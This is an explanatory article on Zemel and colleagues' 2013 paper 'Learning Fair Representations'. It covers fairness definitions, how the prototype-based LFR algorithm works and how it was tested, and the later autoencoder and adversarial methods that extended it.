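# "Learning Fair Representations" (2013) and the research programme it started

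## What problem did the 2013 paper set out to solve?

*Learning Fair Representations* (2013) proposed a way to re-encode data about people so that it stays useful for prediction while hiding which protected group each person belongs to. Richard Zemel, Yu Wu, Kevin Swersky and Toniann Pitassi of the University of Toronto and Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft Research published it in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, held in Atlanta in June 2013. They were concerned with classifiers, which are programs that learn from past cases to sort new ones into classes, such as loan applicants into good and bad risks. Lenders, insurers, police forces and universities increasingly relied on such programs, and a classifier that learns from past decisions also learns any bias in them.

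"Learning Fair Representations" set out to train an encoder, a function that turns a person's data X into a new representation, Z. Z should meet two conflicting goals, keeping as much of X as possible and revealing nothing about the protected attribute S, the group membership (such as sex or age band) that decisions should not depend on. Anyone could then train on Z instead of X, which would, according to the paper, "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier".

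### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

A much simpler remedy is to delete the column that records sex or race, but other columns carry the same information. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, pointed out that if people of one race live mostly in one district, a credit model that uses addresses can treat them worse without having race as an input. Researchers call this redlining, after the old practice of drawing red lines on a map around minority neighbourhoods. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, used the broader term "redundant encoding" and stressed that such encodings can exist without anyone knowing. They wrote that deleting the "sex" and "interested in" fields from a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide homosexuality, and cited a study that used the preferences of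 a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men.

How much deletion helps varies a good deal. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained decision trees with and without the protected attribute on four datasets and measured the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions, in percentage points:

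| Dataset | Gap with the attribute | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.09 | 9.32 |
| US census income | 16.48 | 16.65 |
| US communities and crime | 40.14 | 38.07 |
| Dutch census 2001 | 34.91 | 17.92 |

Only on the Dutch data did deletion make much difference, and even there half the gap remained.

A classifier can also widen a gap in the data. In a US income dataset that Kamishima and colleagues discuss, the share of men with a high income exceeds the share of women by 0.19. A naive Bayes classifier (a simple probabilistic model) trained with the sex column produced a gap of 0.34 in its predictions, and one trained without it still produced a gap of 0.28. High-earning women were rare in the data, and learning algorithms tend to drop rare patterns to generalise. In a simulation from the Stanford course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, an artificial ZIP code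 stood in for group membership, and the gap grew from 0.105 to 0.147 when the group column was removed. The second model also lost the variable for people's real ability to repay, so the missing group column cannot explain the whole change.

### What would count as fair

So one has to look at the decisions themselves, which researchers assess using several definitions of fairness. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, means equal rates of positive decisions in both groups. Kamiran and Calders illustrate it with ten job applicants. Four of the five men and two of the five women got the job, so the rates are 80% and 40%, which misses parity by 40 percentage points.

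Parity leaves out what each person actually went on to do. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true outcome is positive, and base rates often differ. In the court records from Broward County, Florida, that Stanford analyses, 52.3% of Black defendants and 39.1% of white defendants had a new arrest within two years. (The outcome is "positive" only in the statistician's sense, and it depends on where police patrol as well as on who offends.)

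In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) defined equalized odds, which holds when the decision does not depend on the group among people with the same true outcome. For yes-or-no decisions, this means that the groups have equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that informs bail decisions in Broward County, meets neither condition. It rated 71.5% of Black defendants who reoffended as medium or high risk, compared with 50.4% of white defendants who did. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the figures were 42.3% and 22.0%.

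Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar treatment. It compares pairs of people instead of group averages. On a dissimilarity scale from 0 to 1, if two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and the first has a 70% chance of a loan, the second's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

This is needed as well as parity because a decision-maker can meet parity and still treat people badly. In a case from Google's *Fairness*, a set of online lessons, a school accepts 20% of majority applicants and 20% of minority applicants. Yet it accepts 46% of the qualified majority students and only 27% (4 of 15) of the qualified minority students. Zemel and colleagues give an example of deliberate unfairness. An employer interviews candidates from both groups at the same rate, but picks unqualified members of the protected group, expecting them to fail. An auditor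 who counts interviews will find nothing wrong, and the employer can go on discriminating at the hiring stage.

Dwork and colleagues had described the same trick as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the failures build up a bad record that seems to justify later discrimination. They thought a milder version was already happening at firms whose auditors checked the number of minority interviews but not whether the best minority candidates were among them. A firm can do the same damage without malice if it picks protected candidates at random. Hardt and colleagues noted that a classifier with little training data on one of the groups may do so too. If the measure of similarity is sound, individual fairness rules the trick out, because a qualified member of the protected group is close to a qualified outsider and must have nearly the same chance of being picked.

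### Repairing the labels or the classifier

Several earlier methods aimed only at parity. Kamiran and Calders, who first published their approach in 2009 in *Classifying without discriminating*, changed the labels in the training data. For the ten job applicants, their method scores everyone with a preliminary model and then makes one swap. The rejected woman with the highest score (40%) is relabelled as accepted, and the accepted man with the lowest score (69%) is relabelled as rejected. Each group then has three acceptances out of five, and an ordinary classifier is trained on the altered data. Kamishima and colleagues left the labels alone and added a penalty to the training of a logistic regression. The penalty grows with the mutual information between the prediction and the protected attribute, which measures how much you can learn about one from the other. An adjustable weight sets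 how much accuracy to give up to reduce it. Both methods correct only one kind of decision. Corrected hiring labels don't help someone predict loan defaults from the same records, and a penalised classifier makes only the prediction it was trained to make. Zemel and colleagues regarded their own method as closer to the penalty approach, but they applied the penalty to the representation so that other classifiers could reuse it.

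### Fairness through awareness

The idea of an intermediate mapping came from *Fairness Through Awareness*, which Dwork, Moritz Hardt, Pitassi, Omer Reingold and Zemel presented to theoretical computer scientists in 2012. Three of the five later co-wrote the 2013 paper.

Dwork and colleagues begin with a similarity metric, a function $d(x,y)$ that gives the distance between any two people for one task. For lending, it might measure difference in creditworthiness. They wanted the metric to be public and open to revision, and they expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. The "awareness" in "Fairness Through Awareness" refers to this metric, which can take group membership into account where that matters. Suppose the most talented students in one community go into engineering, while those in another go into finance. A recruiter who ignores candidates' communities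 and looks only for people in finance will miss the most talented students from the first.

The classifier in this framework is a lottery. It assigns each person $x$ a probability distribution $\mu_x$ over the possible outcomes, and the fairness condition is that for every pair of people

$$D(\mu_x,\mu_y)\le d(x,y).$$

$D$ is the statistical distance between two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, it is the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. The constraint on $D$ is called a Lipschitz condition. Two people at distance 0 must face identical odds, and there is no constraint at distance 1. Decisions are randomized because any hard cut-off would give some pair of nearly identical applicants opposite results.

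Many classifiers meet the condition, including the useless one that gives everybody the same odds. To choose among them, the authors bring in the vendor, the party that wants to classify people for its own ends. A loss function $L(x,a)$ records what it costs the vendor if person $x$ receives outcome $a$. The task is then to

$$\text{minimise}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu_x}L(x,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\mu_x,\mu_y)\le d(x,y)\ \text{for all } x,y.$$

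The unknowns are the probabilities $\mu_x(a)$. The loss is linear in them, and the constraints can be written as linear inequalities, so the problem is a linear program that standard solvers can optimize in time polynomial in the number of people and outcomes. The vendor gets the highest utility that the fairness condition permits. Two advertisers can use the same creditworthiness metric even if one is looking for people with good credit and the other for people with poor credit.

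Whether a classifier of this kind also satisfies statistical parity depends on how far apart the groups are. The Earthmover distance is the smallest average distance between counterparts that can be achieved by matching each member of one group with a member of the other (using fractions of people if the groups differ in size). Since the chances of any two counterparts differ by at most the distance between them, the groups' average chances differ by at most the Earthmover distance. If it is 0.05, the gap can be no more than five percentage points. When distances never exceed 1, this bound is provably tight, meaning that some permitted classifier produces a gap exactly that large.

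For groups that are far apart, individual fairness therefore does little to ensure parity. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, the protected group makes up a tenth of the population, and nine in ten of its members fall into a low-credit cluster along with an equal number of outsiders. Individual fairness allows a vendor to show the better loan offer only to the high-credit cluster, so most of the protected group never sees it. If parity is also required, the protected members of the low-credit cluster must get roughly the same treatment as the population outside their group, and their low-credit neighbours must be treated the same as they are. Everyone then has nearly the same chance of seeing the offer, regardless of the vendor's preferences. Dwork and colleagues suggested keeping parity, keeping the similarity condition within each group, and relaxing it between groups. They called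 this fair affirmative action.

### Regulator and vendor

The framework assumes that the vendor cannot be trusted. Its model case was an advertising network, [x+1], which sorted website visitors into 66 market segments; the bank Capital One then used the segment to decide which credit card to show. The framework makes the party that holds the data responsible for fairness and lets the vendor pursue its own interest with the data it receives. Zemel and colleagues kept this arrangement. In their version, an impartial party, such as a regulator, builds the representation, and vendors may base their decisions only on that representation.

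This works because this kind of fairness is preserved under further processing. If a mapping satisfies the Lipschitz condition, so does anything a vendor computes from its output. Similarly, if both groups have the same distribution over Z, any rule that uses only Z produces positive decisions at the same rate in both. The regulator can therefore produce the mapping once, without ever inspecting a vendor's code or monitoring its training runs. A general-purpose representation also suits this arrangement better than the linear program, in which the mapping depends on the vendor's loss function and a vendor with different aims needs a new run. An encoding that keeps most of the information in X can serve vendors whose purposes the regulator doesn't yet know.

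### Two gaps in the earlier framework

Zemel and colleagues named two obstacles to putting the 2012 design into practice. The first is that someone has to supply the metric, a fair measure of how similar any two people are. This moves much of the difficulty into defining the metric, because anyone who can do that has already settled most of what was in dispute. Dwork and colleagues had conceded that this was among the most challenging parts of their framework. They pointed to credit scores as metrics already in use and considered asking a panel of experts about selected pairs of people, but left open how many questions the panel would have to answer.

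Hardt and colleagues later cited this difficulty when they based their own criterion on outcomes. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) replaced the full metric with a limited number of queries to it. Its guarantee is weaker and covers only a chosen collection of comparisons, because a guarantee for every pair is impossible with only a sample of distances.

The other obstacle was that the mapping did not extend to new people. The linear program returns a table with one row of probabilities for each person on the list, so an applicant who arrives later has no row. Dwork and colleagues had flagged this too, and a technical remark later in their paper gives a partial answer, which is to assign the newcomer the row of the nearest person in the table. If that person is never more than ε away, the fairness condition weakens by at most 2ε. But finding the nearest person requires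 the metric, which was the first obstacle.

Zemel and colleagues responded by turning the whole task into a learning problem. Their algorithm, LFR (Learned Fair Representations), uses a training sample to learn both a mapping that applies to any possible input and a restricted form of the distance function.

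## How does the algorithm work, and what did its experiments show?

LFR describes each person by how close they are to a small set of K prototypes. A prototype is an invented person, a point $v_k$ in the same space as the real records, with its own values for education, hours worked and every other attribute. The algorithm learns where to place the prototypes and assigns each real person to each one with some probability.

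According to the lecture slides *Approaches to Fair Classification* (Pitassi and Zemel, 2019), the project first trained the encoder against an adversary, a second program trained to predict S from Z. Training alternated between the two and was unstable. Restricting Z to K discrete values, the prototypes, made the problem tractable, because hiding the group then only requires matching two lists of K averages, one for each group.

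### From a record to K probabilities

The probability that person $n$ goes to prototype $k$ falls with the distance $d$ between them:

$$M_{n,k}=P(Z=k\mid x_n)=\frac{\exp(-d(x_n,v_k))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(-d(x_n,v_j))}.$$

This function, the softmax, makes the K probabilities positive and add up to 1. With two prototypes, someone at distances 1 and 2 from them gets probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. The formula works on any record, so it can also encode people who were not in the training sample, which the 2012 linear program could not do. Zemel and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 prototypes, and found that using more prototypes improved accuracy but worsened fairness.

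During training, the algorithm uses these probabilities both to rebuild the original record and to predict the outcome:

$$\hat x_n=\sum_{k=1}^{K}M_{n,k}\,v_k,\qquad \hat y_n=\sum_{k=1}^{K}M_{n,k}\,w_k.$$

The algorithm rebuilds each person's record as an average of the prototypes, weighted by that person's probabilities of being assigned to each one. It makes its prediction by using the same weights to average K learned scores, $w_k$. Each score lies between 0 and 1 and acts as one prototype's chance of a positive outcome. If there are two prototypes with scores of 0.9 and 0.2, a person with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27 gets a prediction of 0.71.

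### The objective

The algorithm minimises a weighted sum of three losses,

$$L=A_z L_z+A_x L_x+A_y L_y,$$

where

$$L_z=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|M_k^+-M_k^-\right|,$$

$$L_x=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert x_n-\hat x_n\rVert^2,$$

$$L_y=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl[-y_n\log\hat y_n-(1-y_n)\log(1-\hat y_n)\bigr].$$

$M_k^+$ is the average probability of prototype $k$ among members of the protected group in the training data, and $M_k^-$ is the average among everyone else. $L_z$ is therefore zero when the two groups have the same average probability for every prototype. $L_x$ grows as the rebuilt records differ more from the real ones. $L_y$ is the usual loss for predicted probabilities and is largest for confident mistakes. Without $L_x$, nothing in the training would make the encoder keep information that doesn't help with this one prediction.

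The experimenter chooses the three weights $A_z$, $A_x$ and $A_y$. A standard optimizer, L-BFGS, then jointly adjusts the prototypes, their scores and further weights in the distance function.

As printed, the terms are on very different scales. $L_x$ and $L_y$ are sums over all N people, while $L_z$ is at most 2, which it reaches when the groups use entirely different prototypes. With equal weights and 20,000 people in the training data, an average improvement of just over 0.0001 per person in $L_y$ would outweigh moving from total separation to perfect parity. Zemel and colleagues tried fairness weights only up to 10, which would not change this much. They probably divided the sums by N in their code, since LFR did reach low discrimination, but they do not mention this in the paper. In AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, the default weights are 50 for fairness, 1 for prediction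 and 0.01 for reconstruction. Anyone who re-implements LFR has to decide how to scale the terms before choosing weights, and weights that work well in one implementation may be useless in another.

### Feature weights that differ by group

The distance function gives each of the D attributes its own learned weight:

$$d(x_n,v_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{D}\alpha_i\,(x_{n,i}-v_{k,i})^2.$$

An attribute with a large $\alpha_i$ counts heavily when the algorithm decides which prototypes a person resembles. LFR learns two sets of these weights, $\alpha^+$ for the protected group and $\alpha^-$ for everyone else, because the qualities that predict success may differ between groups, as with the engineering and finance students of the 2012 paper. "Learning Fair Representations" calls this the inversion problem. On the Adult income data, the weights for men and women differed most on "never married", which counted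 for more among women.

Because there are two sets of weights, one for each group, the regulator needs to know S for every new person to choose which set to apply. Two people who differ only in S can also get different encodings. Suppose there is one attribute, with prototypes at 0 and 1, and two applicants from different groups both have the value 0.2. If the weight is 1 for one group and 4 for the other, the applicants' probabilities for the nearer prototype are 0.65 and 0.92.

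That is awkward for a method that claims individual fairness. Zemel and colleagues argue that LFR sends nearby people to similar representations because it uses one mapping for everybody in a group. This applies only to pairs within a group, and even there the formula only tends to produce similar representations, since no term in the objective compares one person with another. Dwork and colleagues also let group membership count in the similarity metric, which Zemel and colleagues could cite in their defence. But that metric was supposed to be public, whereas LFR's weights are whatever minimises L. Those weights may reflect a real difference in what predicts success, or they may only help the two sets of averages to match.

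A later experiment suggests that group membership has a large effect on LFR's encodings. In *iFair* (2018), Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum generated 100 artificial people with two ordinary attributes and an outcome, then assigned them to groups in three ways without changing anything else. LFR's encodings changed markedly with the assignment, while those of their own method, which has no parity term, hardly changed. LFR did better on statistical parity but worse on accuracy and on giving similar people similar predictions. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the feature weights, because reassigning the groups also changes the parity term, $L_z$.

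### Why equal averages give equal predictions

$L_z$ is defined on the representation, but it affects decisions because each prediction $\hat y_n$ is a weighted sum of the prototype scores $w_k$. The average prediction is $\sum_k M_k^+ w_k$ for the protected group and $\sum_k M_k^- w_k$ for everyone else. If $M_k^+=M_k^-$ for every prototype, the two averages are equal whatever the scores are.

Suppose there are two prototypes with scores $w=(0.9,\,0.2)$, and the groups' average assignments are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8). Then

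$$L_z=|0.7-0.2|+|0.3-0.8|=1.0,$$

and the mean predictions are

$$0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.2=0.69,\qquad 0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.2=0.34.$$

The gap of 0.35 shrinks to zero as the averages converge. It is never more than half of $L_z$, because the scores stay between 0 and 1 and a group that has more probability than the other at some prototypes must have equally less at the rest.

Zemel and colleagues also argue that a small $L_z$ means that Z and S have little mutual information, so knowing Z barely helps to predict a person's group. This is true on average over the population but can fail for a prototype that hardly anyone uses. If 0.2% of women and no men are assigned to a prototype, it adds only 0.002 to $L_z$, yet everyone assigned to it is a woman.

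### A sampled prototype and a probability vector

All this depends on what the vendor receives. Suppose there are two prototypes and two groups of two people. In one group, both people have a probability of 0.5 for the first prototype. In the other, one person has 0.9 and the other has 0.1. Both groups average 0.5, so $L_z$ is zero.

Suppose the regulator draws one prototype at random for each person, according to these probabilities, and passes only that prototype to the vendor. Members of both groups have the same chance of getting each prototype. The vendor therefore learns nothing about S from the prototype, and every rule based on it satisfies parity.

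If the regulator passes on the probabilities, the vendor can tell which group each person belongs to. Anyone with (0.5, 0.5) is in the first group, and anyone with (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9) is in the second. Even a vendor who isn't trying to identify the groups can treat them differently. A rule that accepts people whose first probability is above 0.6 selects nobody from the first group and half of the second. The model's own predictions have the same problem. With scores of 0.9 and 0.2, everyone in the first group gets a prediction of 0.55, while people in the second get either 0.83 or 0.27. The group means are equal, but a cut-off at 0.6 again accepts nobody from the first group and half of the second.

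The guarantee in *Fairness Through Awareness* covers the randomly drawn outcome. In its advertising example, the bank sees a visitor's market segment but not the probabilities used to draw it. Some later readers understood LFR the same way. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, described it as a fair clustering in which a person's cluster reveals nothing about S, and the course text *Pre-processing Algorithms* describes the method as assigning each person to one prototype at random. But Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit that includes a version of LFR, passes on the full vector of probabilities.

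"Learning Fair Representations" supports both readings. It defines Z as a random variable with K possible values, and its argument about mutual information applies to that variable. In the experiment testing whether a second vendor could reuse the representation, however, the vendor received the vectors.

A practical reason to prefer vectors is that a single draw from ten prototypes assigns each person to one of ten types partly by chance, so two people with the same record may get different results. The vector keeps far more of X, but equal group averages no longer guarantee parity for every decision rule. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) later bounded the parity gap of any decision by how well S can be predicted from the released data. In the four-person example, a vendor with the vectors can predict S perfectly.

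### The experiments

Zemel and colleagues tested LFR on three datasets:

| Dataset | People | Attributes | Outcome to predict | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 20 | Good or bad credit | Age |
| Adult income | 45,222 | 14 | Income above $50,000 | Gender |
| Heritage Health | 147,473 | 1,157 | Any days in hospital that year | Age over 65 |

The health data came from a prediction contest, and the authors used the winning team's attributes. (The slides by Pitassi and Zemel list 139 attributes instead of 1,157.)

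"Learning Fair Representations" compares LFR with three other methods: ordinary logistic regression, with no correction for fairness; Fair Naive Bayes, which is Kamiran and Calders's relabelling method, in four variants; and Kamishima and colleagues' logistic regression with a penalty for prejudice, tested at five penalty strengths. For LFR, the reconstruction weight was fixed at 0.01, and the search covered five values of $A_y$ and six of $A_z$, including zero. These 30 combinations gave LFR more chances of a good setting than the other methods had.

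"Learning Fair Representations" chose each method's setting on a validation set, once by the lowest discrimination and once by the largest difference between accuracy and discrimination, and reported results on separate test data. Accuracy is 1 minus the average of $|y_n-\hat y_n|$, and discrimination is the absolute difference between the two groups' average $\hat y_n$. Neither formula includes a cut-off for turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions, although the text refers to the proportion of positive classifications. If $\hat y_n$ is LFR's raw probability, discrimination is the gap that a small $L_z$ keeps small, and the four people above would have a discrimination of 0. If the paper applied a cut-off first, low discrimination is a more impressive result, because a small $L_z$ does not guarantee it.

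Consistency is their measure of individual fairness. It compares each person's prediction with those of the $k$ most similar people, and a value near 1 should mean that similar people get similar predictions. The printed formula is

$$1-\frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{n}\Bigl|\hat y_n-\sum_{j\in kNN(x_n)}\hat y_j\Bigr|.$$

The formula has $k$ in the wrong place, so it subtracts the sum of the neighbours' predictions instead of their average. With five neighbours and a prediction of 1 for everybody, it gives $1-|1-5|/5=0.2$, even though the predictions are perfectly consistent. If everyone gets 0, it gives 1. Dividing the sum over neighbours by $k$ before subtracting it gives 1 in both cases. Lahoti and colleagues mention fixing "a minor bug" in the formula, and AIF360's documentation reproduced it as printed in one version and corrected it in a later one. The error may be only a misprint, but the paper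 doesn't show whether the reported scores were calculated with it.

"Learning Fair Representations" presents its main results as bar charts and reports that LFR reached very low discrimination on all three datasets under both selection rules, with fairly high accuracy. Fair Naive Bayes did well on Adult but much worse on the larger health dataset. The penalised logistic regression limited discrimination more reliably but did not match LFR overall. The authors found this surprising, because LFR does not minimise discrimination directly and must also preserve information about the records. LFR also had the best consistency on every dataset, which they thought was likely due to the reconstruction term.

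The experiments omit an easy comparison with a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone. In the version of the Adult data that Lahoti and colleagues used, 12% of women and 31% of men have high incomes, so this classifier would be right for at least 69% of people, with no discrimination and perfect consistency. "Fairly high accuracy" on this dataset is informative only to the extent that it exceeds that figure. A perfectly accurate classifier would have a discrimination score of 0.19, the difference between the two rates, so reducing the score to zero necessarily loses some accuracy.

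"Learning Fair Representations" also tests how much the representation reveals about S. A predictor of S trained on the K probabilities had accuracy much closer to 0.5, the level of random guessing, than one trained on the raw attributes other than S. The paper acknowledges that this result is specific to its predictor, another weighted sum of the probabilities. When the group averages match, such a predictor gives both groups the same average score, so it is poorly suited to finding a pattern like the one in the four-person example.

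They then compared the groups' average probabilities for each prototype. On Adult test data, the largest difference between men and women was 0.0027, and the other datasets gave similar results. With ten prototypes, $L_z$ would be at most 0.027, and the mean predictions could differ by no more than about 0.014. This is good evidence that the averages stay nearly equal for new people and that a sampled prototype would reveal very little about someone's group, but it doesn't show how much the individual vectors reveal.

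The last experiment tested whether the learned representation could be reused for a different prediction. The researchers removed age from the Adult data and trained LFR as before, with gender as S and income as the outcome. A linear predictor, standing in for a second vendor, then predicted age from each person's vector of probabilities. Its accuracy was less than 7% below that of a linear predictor that used the original records, and its discrimination between men and women was more than 97% lower.

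The small loss of accuracy is encouraging, since the encoder was trained to predict income, without any data on age. The fall in discrimination is less informative. A linear predictor's score is a weighted sum of the probabilities, so if the groups have equal average probabilities, they also have equal mean scores, whatever the predictor is trained to predict. "Learning Fair Representations" does not test a vendor that uses a decision tree or any other nonlinear method, for which the guarantee can fail.

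### What the authors left open

Zemel and colleagues named two open problems. First, every formulation of fairness so far tried to remove all differences between groups, even when the outcome really is related to group membership. Members of one population might, for example, be much more likely than others to succeed at university. LFR could handle a quota, meaning a fixed but unequal ratio of positive decisions, but they wanted a more general framework that required neither equality nor quotas. The second problem, which they considered related, was how to analyse an existing classifier to determine how fair it is.

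The other problem was that the prototypes describe people coarsely, in terms of K clusters. The authors wanted to replace them with what they called multi-dimensional distributed representations, in which many numbers jointly describe a person. They expected these to allow more accurate predictions and more reuse on new tasks, if someone could find a way to keep them fair.

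## What did later researchers change, and how is the original used today?

Later researchers kept the outline of the 2013 objective, which rewards reconstructing the data, making accurate predictions and concealing the group, but replaced the two parts that limited it. They replaced the prototypes with neural networks that encode each person as many continuous numbers, as Zemel and colleagues had hoped. They also replaced $L_z$, which compares only the groups' average probabilities, with stricter tests of whether the groups' encodings differ.

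### Comparing whole distributions

*The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) made both changes. Two of its five authors, Swersky and Zemel, had worked on LFR. The paper criticised $L_z$ with a case much like the four-person example, in which the groups' averages match but each person's vector still reveals their group.

Their model is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns a record into a normal distribution over possible encodings, and the decoder rebuilds the record from an encoding $z$ drawn from that distribution. The decoder also receives S, so $z$ does not have to carry it. If we leave out the terms that involve the outcome, training maximises

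$$\sum_n\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x_n,s_n)}\bigl[\log p(x_n|z,s_n)\bigr]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z|x_n,s_n)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr)\Bigr)-\beta\,\ell_{\mathrm{MMD}}.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second pulls everyone's distribution towards the same standard normal, whichever group they belong to. Information about S can still leak into the encoding, especially when the outcome is correlated with S, and the last term penalises this. It is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD),

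$$\ell_{\mathrm{MMD}}=\bigl\lVert \operatorname{mean}_{S=0}\psi(z)-\operatorname{mean}_{S=1}\psi(z)\bigr\rVert^2,$$

where $\psi$ turns each encoding into a long list of nonlinear features. In the four-person example, both groups have an average probability of 0.5 for the first prototype, but the average of the squared probability is 0.25 in one group and 0.41 in the other. MMD compares so many features of this kind that, with enough data and a suitable $\psi$, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

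Louizos and colleagues tested the model on the three datasets from the 2013 paper, using the same splits and an LFR baseline with 50 prototypes. (Their text lists the protected attribute as gender for the German data and age for Adult, the reverse of the 2013 paper. They coloured their plot of the Adult encodings by sex, so they probably swapped the two in the text.) They also trained a logistic regression and a random forest, which is nonlinear, to predict S from each encoding.

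On Adult, LFR had the highest accuracy and the lowest discrimination, but the random forest could still detect the group from LFR's encoding. The 2013 paper's linear test could easily miss this kind of leakage. The new model hid the group better. On the German data, every method hid the group, though LFR's predictions discriminated more. Accuracy on the health data was uninformative, because only 15% of patients went to hospital and every classifier seemed to predict that nobody would. On that data, the random forest detected the group better than chance from both the new model's encodings and LFR's.

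Louizos and colleagues based each prediction on a random draw from the person's distribution instead of its mean, because they found that the noise helped hide which group the person belonged to. In LFR, passing on a randomly drawn prototype instead of the full vector has a similar effect.

Hiding an attribute can improve the accuracy of predictions when the attribute is unrelated to the outcome. Using photographs of 38 people under five lighting directions, the researchers treated lighting as S, the attribute to hide, and identity as the outcome. Accuracy at predicting the lighting fell from 96% to about 50%, while accuracy at identifying the person rose from 78% to about 85%. In the fairness datasets, S and the outcome are correlated, so removing S tends to make predictions of the outcome less accurate.

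### Training against an adversary

In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey returned to the approach that the LFR project had tried first and given up as unstable. They trained an encoder together with a decoder, a predictor of Y and an adversary that guesses S from Z:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\ \alpha\,C(X,Z)+\beta\,D(S,Z)+\gamma\,E(Y,Z).$$

$C$ is the reconstruction error and $E$ is the prediction error, as in LFR. $D$ is the average log-probability that the adversary assigns to each person's true group. Training adjusts the adversary's parameters, $\phi$, to raise $D$, and the other networks' parameters, $\theta$, to lower the whole sum. Unlike a fixed penalty, which measures the same differences throughout training, an adversary can learn to detect whatever differences remain.

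Training alternates between small updates to the encoder and to the adversary, and neither can get far ahead of the other. The encoder gets only a weak signal about how to improve if the adversary is too good, and a useless one if it is too poor. Edwards and Storkey did not prove that the procedure converges, and they named its instability as a problem for future work.

They compared their method with LFR on Adult and on about 100,000 US hospital records, known as the Diabetes dataset. On the hospital records, the task was to predict readmission, and S was whether the patient was Caucasian. They ran each method with 100 random settings on each of five splits of the data. They scored the results by accuracy minus $t$ times discrimination, for values of $t$ from 0 to 3, whereas the 2013 paper had considered only $t=1$. The adversarial method scored higher at every $t$ on both datasets. The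 difference was statistically significant for most values of $t$ on Adult and for values up to about 2 on Diabetes.

LFR's training often got stuck and depended on the starting point, so it took many attempts to get good results. Edwards and Storkey ran it many times, so the comparison, which LFR lost, was reasonably fair. But their predictor was a logistic regression on top of the encoding, and its scores don't show what a vendor with a more powerful classifier could do. They also used the adversarial approach to remove text from photographs of faces. LFR could hardly do this, because it would have to rebuild every face as an average of a few template images.

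### A different adversary for each definition of fairness

In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), Madras, Creager and colleagues asked which loss the adversary should use. Their method, LAFTR, has the same four networks. They imagined two kinds of vendor, one that cares only about accuracy and one that tries to discriminate. The adversary represents the second kind. If it cannot separate the groups, the decisions of a vendor that cares only about accuracy cannot separate them either.

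For statistical parity, the adversary $h$ tries to maximise

$$L_{\mathrm{Adv}}^{\mathrm{DP}}=1-\sum_{i\in\{0,1\}}\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{D_i}\lvert h(z)-i\rvert,$$

where $D_i$ is the set of people in group $i$. The value is 1 if the adversary identifies everyone's group and 0 if it guesses the same group for everyone. Each group's errors are averaged separately, so a large group cannot drown out a small one, which can happen with the loss that Edwards and Storkey used.

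The best possible adversary's value is an upper limit on the parity gap of any classifier that uses Z. Suppose a vendor uses Z to accept 60% of one group and 40% of the other. An adversary can guess that everyone the vendor accepts belongs to the first group and everyone else to the second. It misclassifies 40% of each group, so its value is $1-0.4-0.4=0.2$, which equals the vendor's parity gap. The best possible adversary does at least this well. In practice, training may produce a much weaker one.

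For equalized odds, the adversary also sees the true outcome, and the loss averages its errors separately in each of the four combinations of group and outcome. For equal opportunity, a weaker condition that requires only one of the two error rates to match across groups, the loss uses only the two combinations with the relevant outcome. On Adult, the adversary designed for a given fairness definition usually gave the best accuracy when the researchers required a small gap between groups under that definition. When they allowed larger gaps, the results were uneven, which they attributed to unstable training.

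Madras and colleagues also tested reuse on ten new tasks, where the 2013 paper had tried only one. They trained an encoder on the Heritage Health data, with age over 70 as S, and froze it. New classifiers, with no correction for fairness, then used the encodings to predict whether patients had made insurance claims for each of the ten medical conditions. The researchers measured unfairness as the gap in false-positive rates between the two age groups plus the gap in false-negative rates.

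LAFTR gave the fairest predictions on seven of the ten tasks and lost only slightly more accuracy than the other transfer methods. On average, its unfairness was about 20% below that of a classifier trained on the raw data. Unfairness fell from 0.419 to 0.199 for one condition, but only from 0.510 to 0.439 for another. Another encoder came from a network trained to make fair predictions on the original task. On new tasks it was, on average, no fairer than an encoder trained without regard to fairness. This supports the 2013 decision to apply the penalty to the representation instead of the prediction.

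The encodings still contained some information about age. A separate network predicted S from them with 76.1% accuracy. It reached 78.7% on encodings trained without a fairness term, and always guessing the larger group would give about 74%. Madras and colleagues compared LAFTR with Edwards and Storkey's loss but not with LFR, so their results don't show how much of the gain over the prototypes comes from the new losses.

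A year later, *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) proposed an encoding that users can modify after training to achieve parity for any protected attribute, or combination of attributes, they choose.

### Testing on unfamiliar tasks

Most later papers nevertheless judged their encoders on the task used to train them. Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) objected in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* that this defeats the purpose of a representation. If researchers train an encoder to predict income and evaluate it only on income, they could replace each person's encoding with a single bit, the predicted answer, and get the same accuracy and fairness. A regulator might even prefer the bit, because unfairness is easy to check when only four yes-or-no rules can use it (always yes, always no, copy it or reverse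 it). But the bit would be useless to a vendor who wanted to predict anything else.

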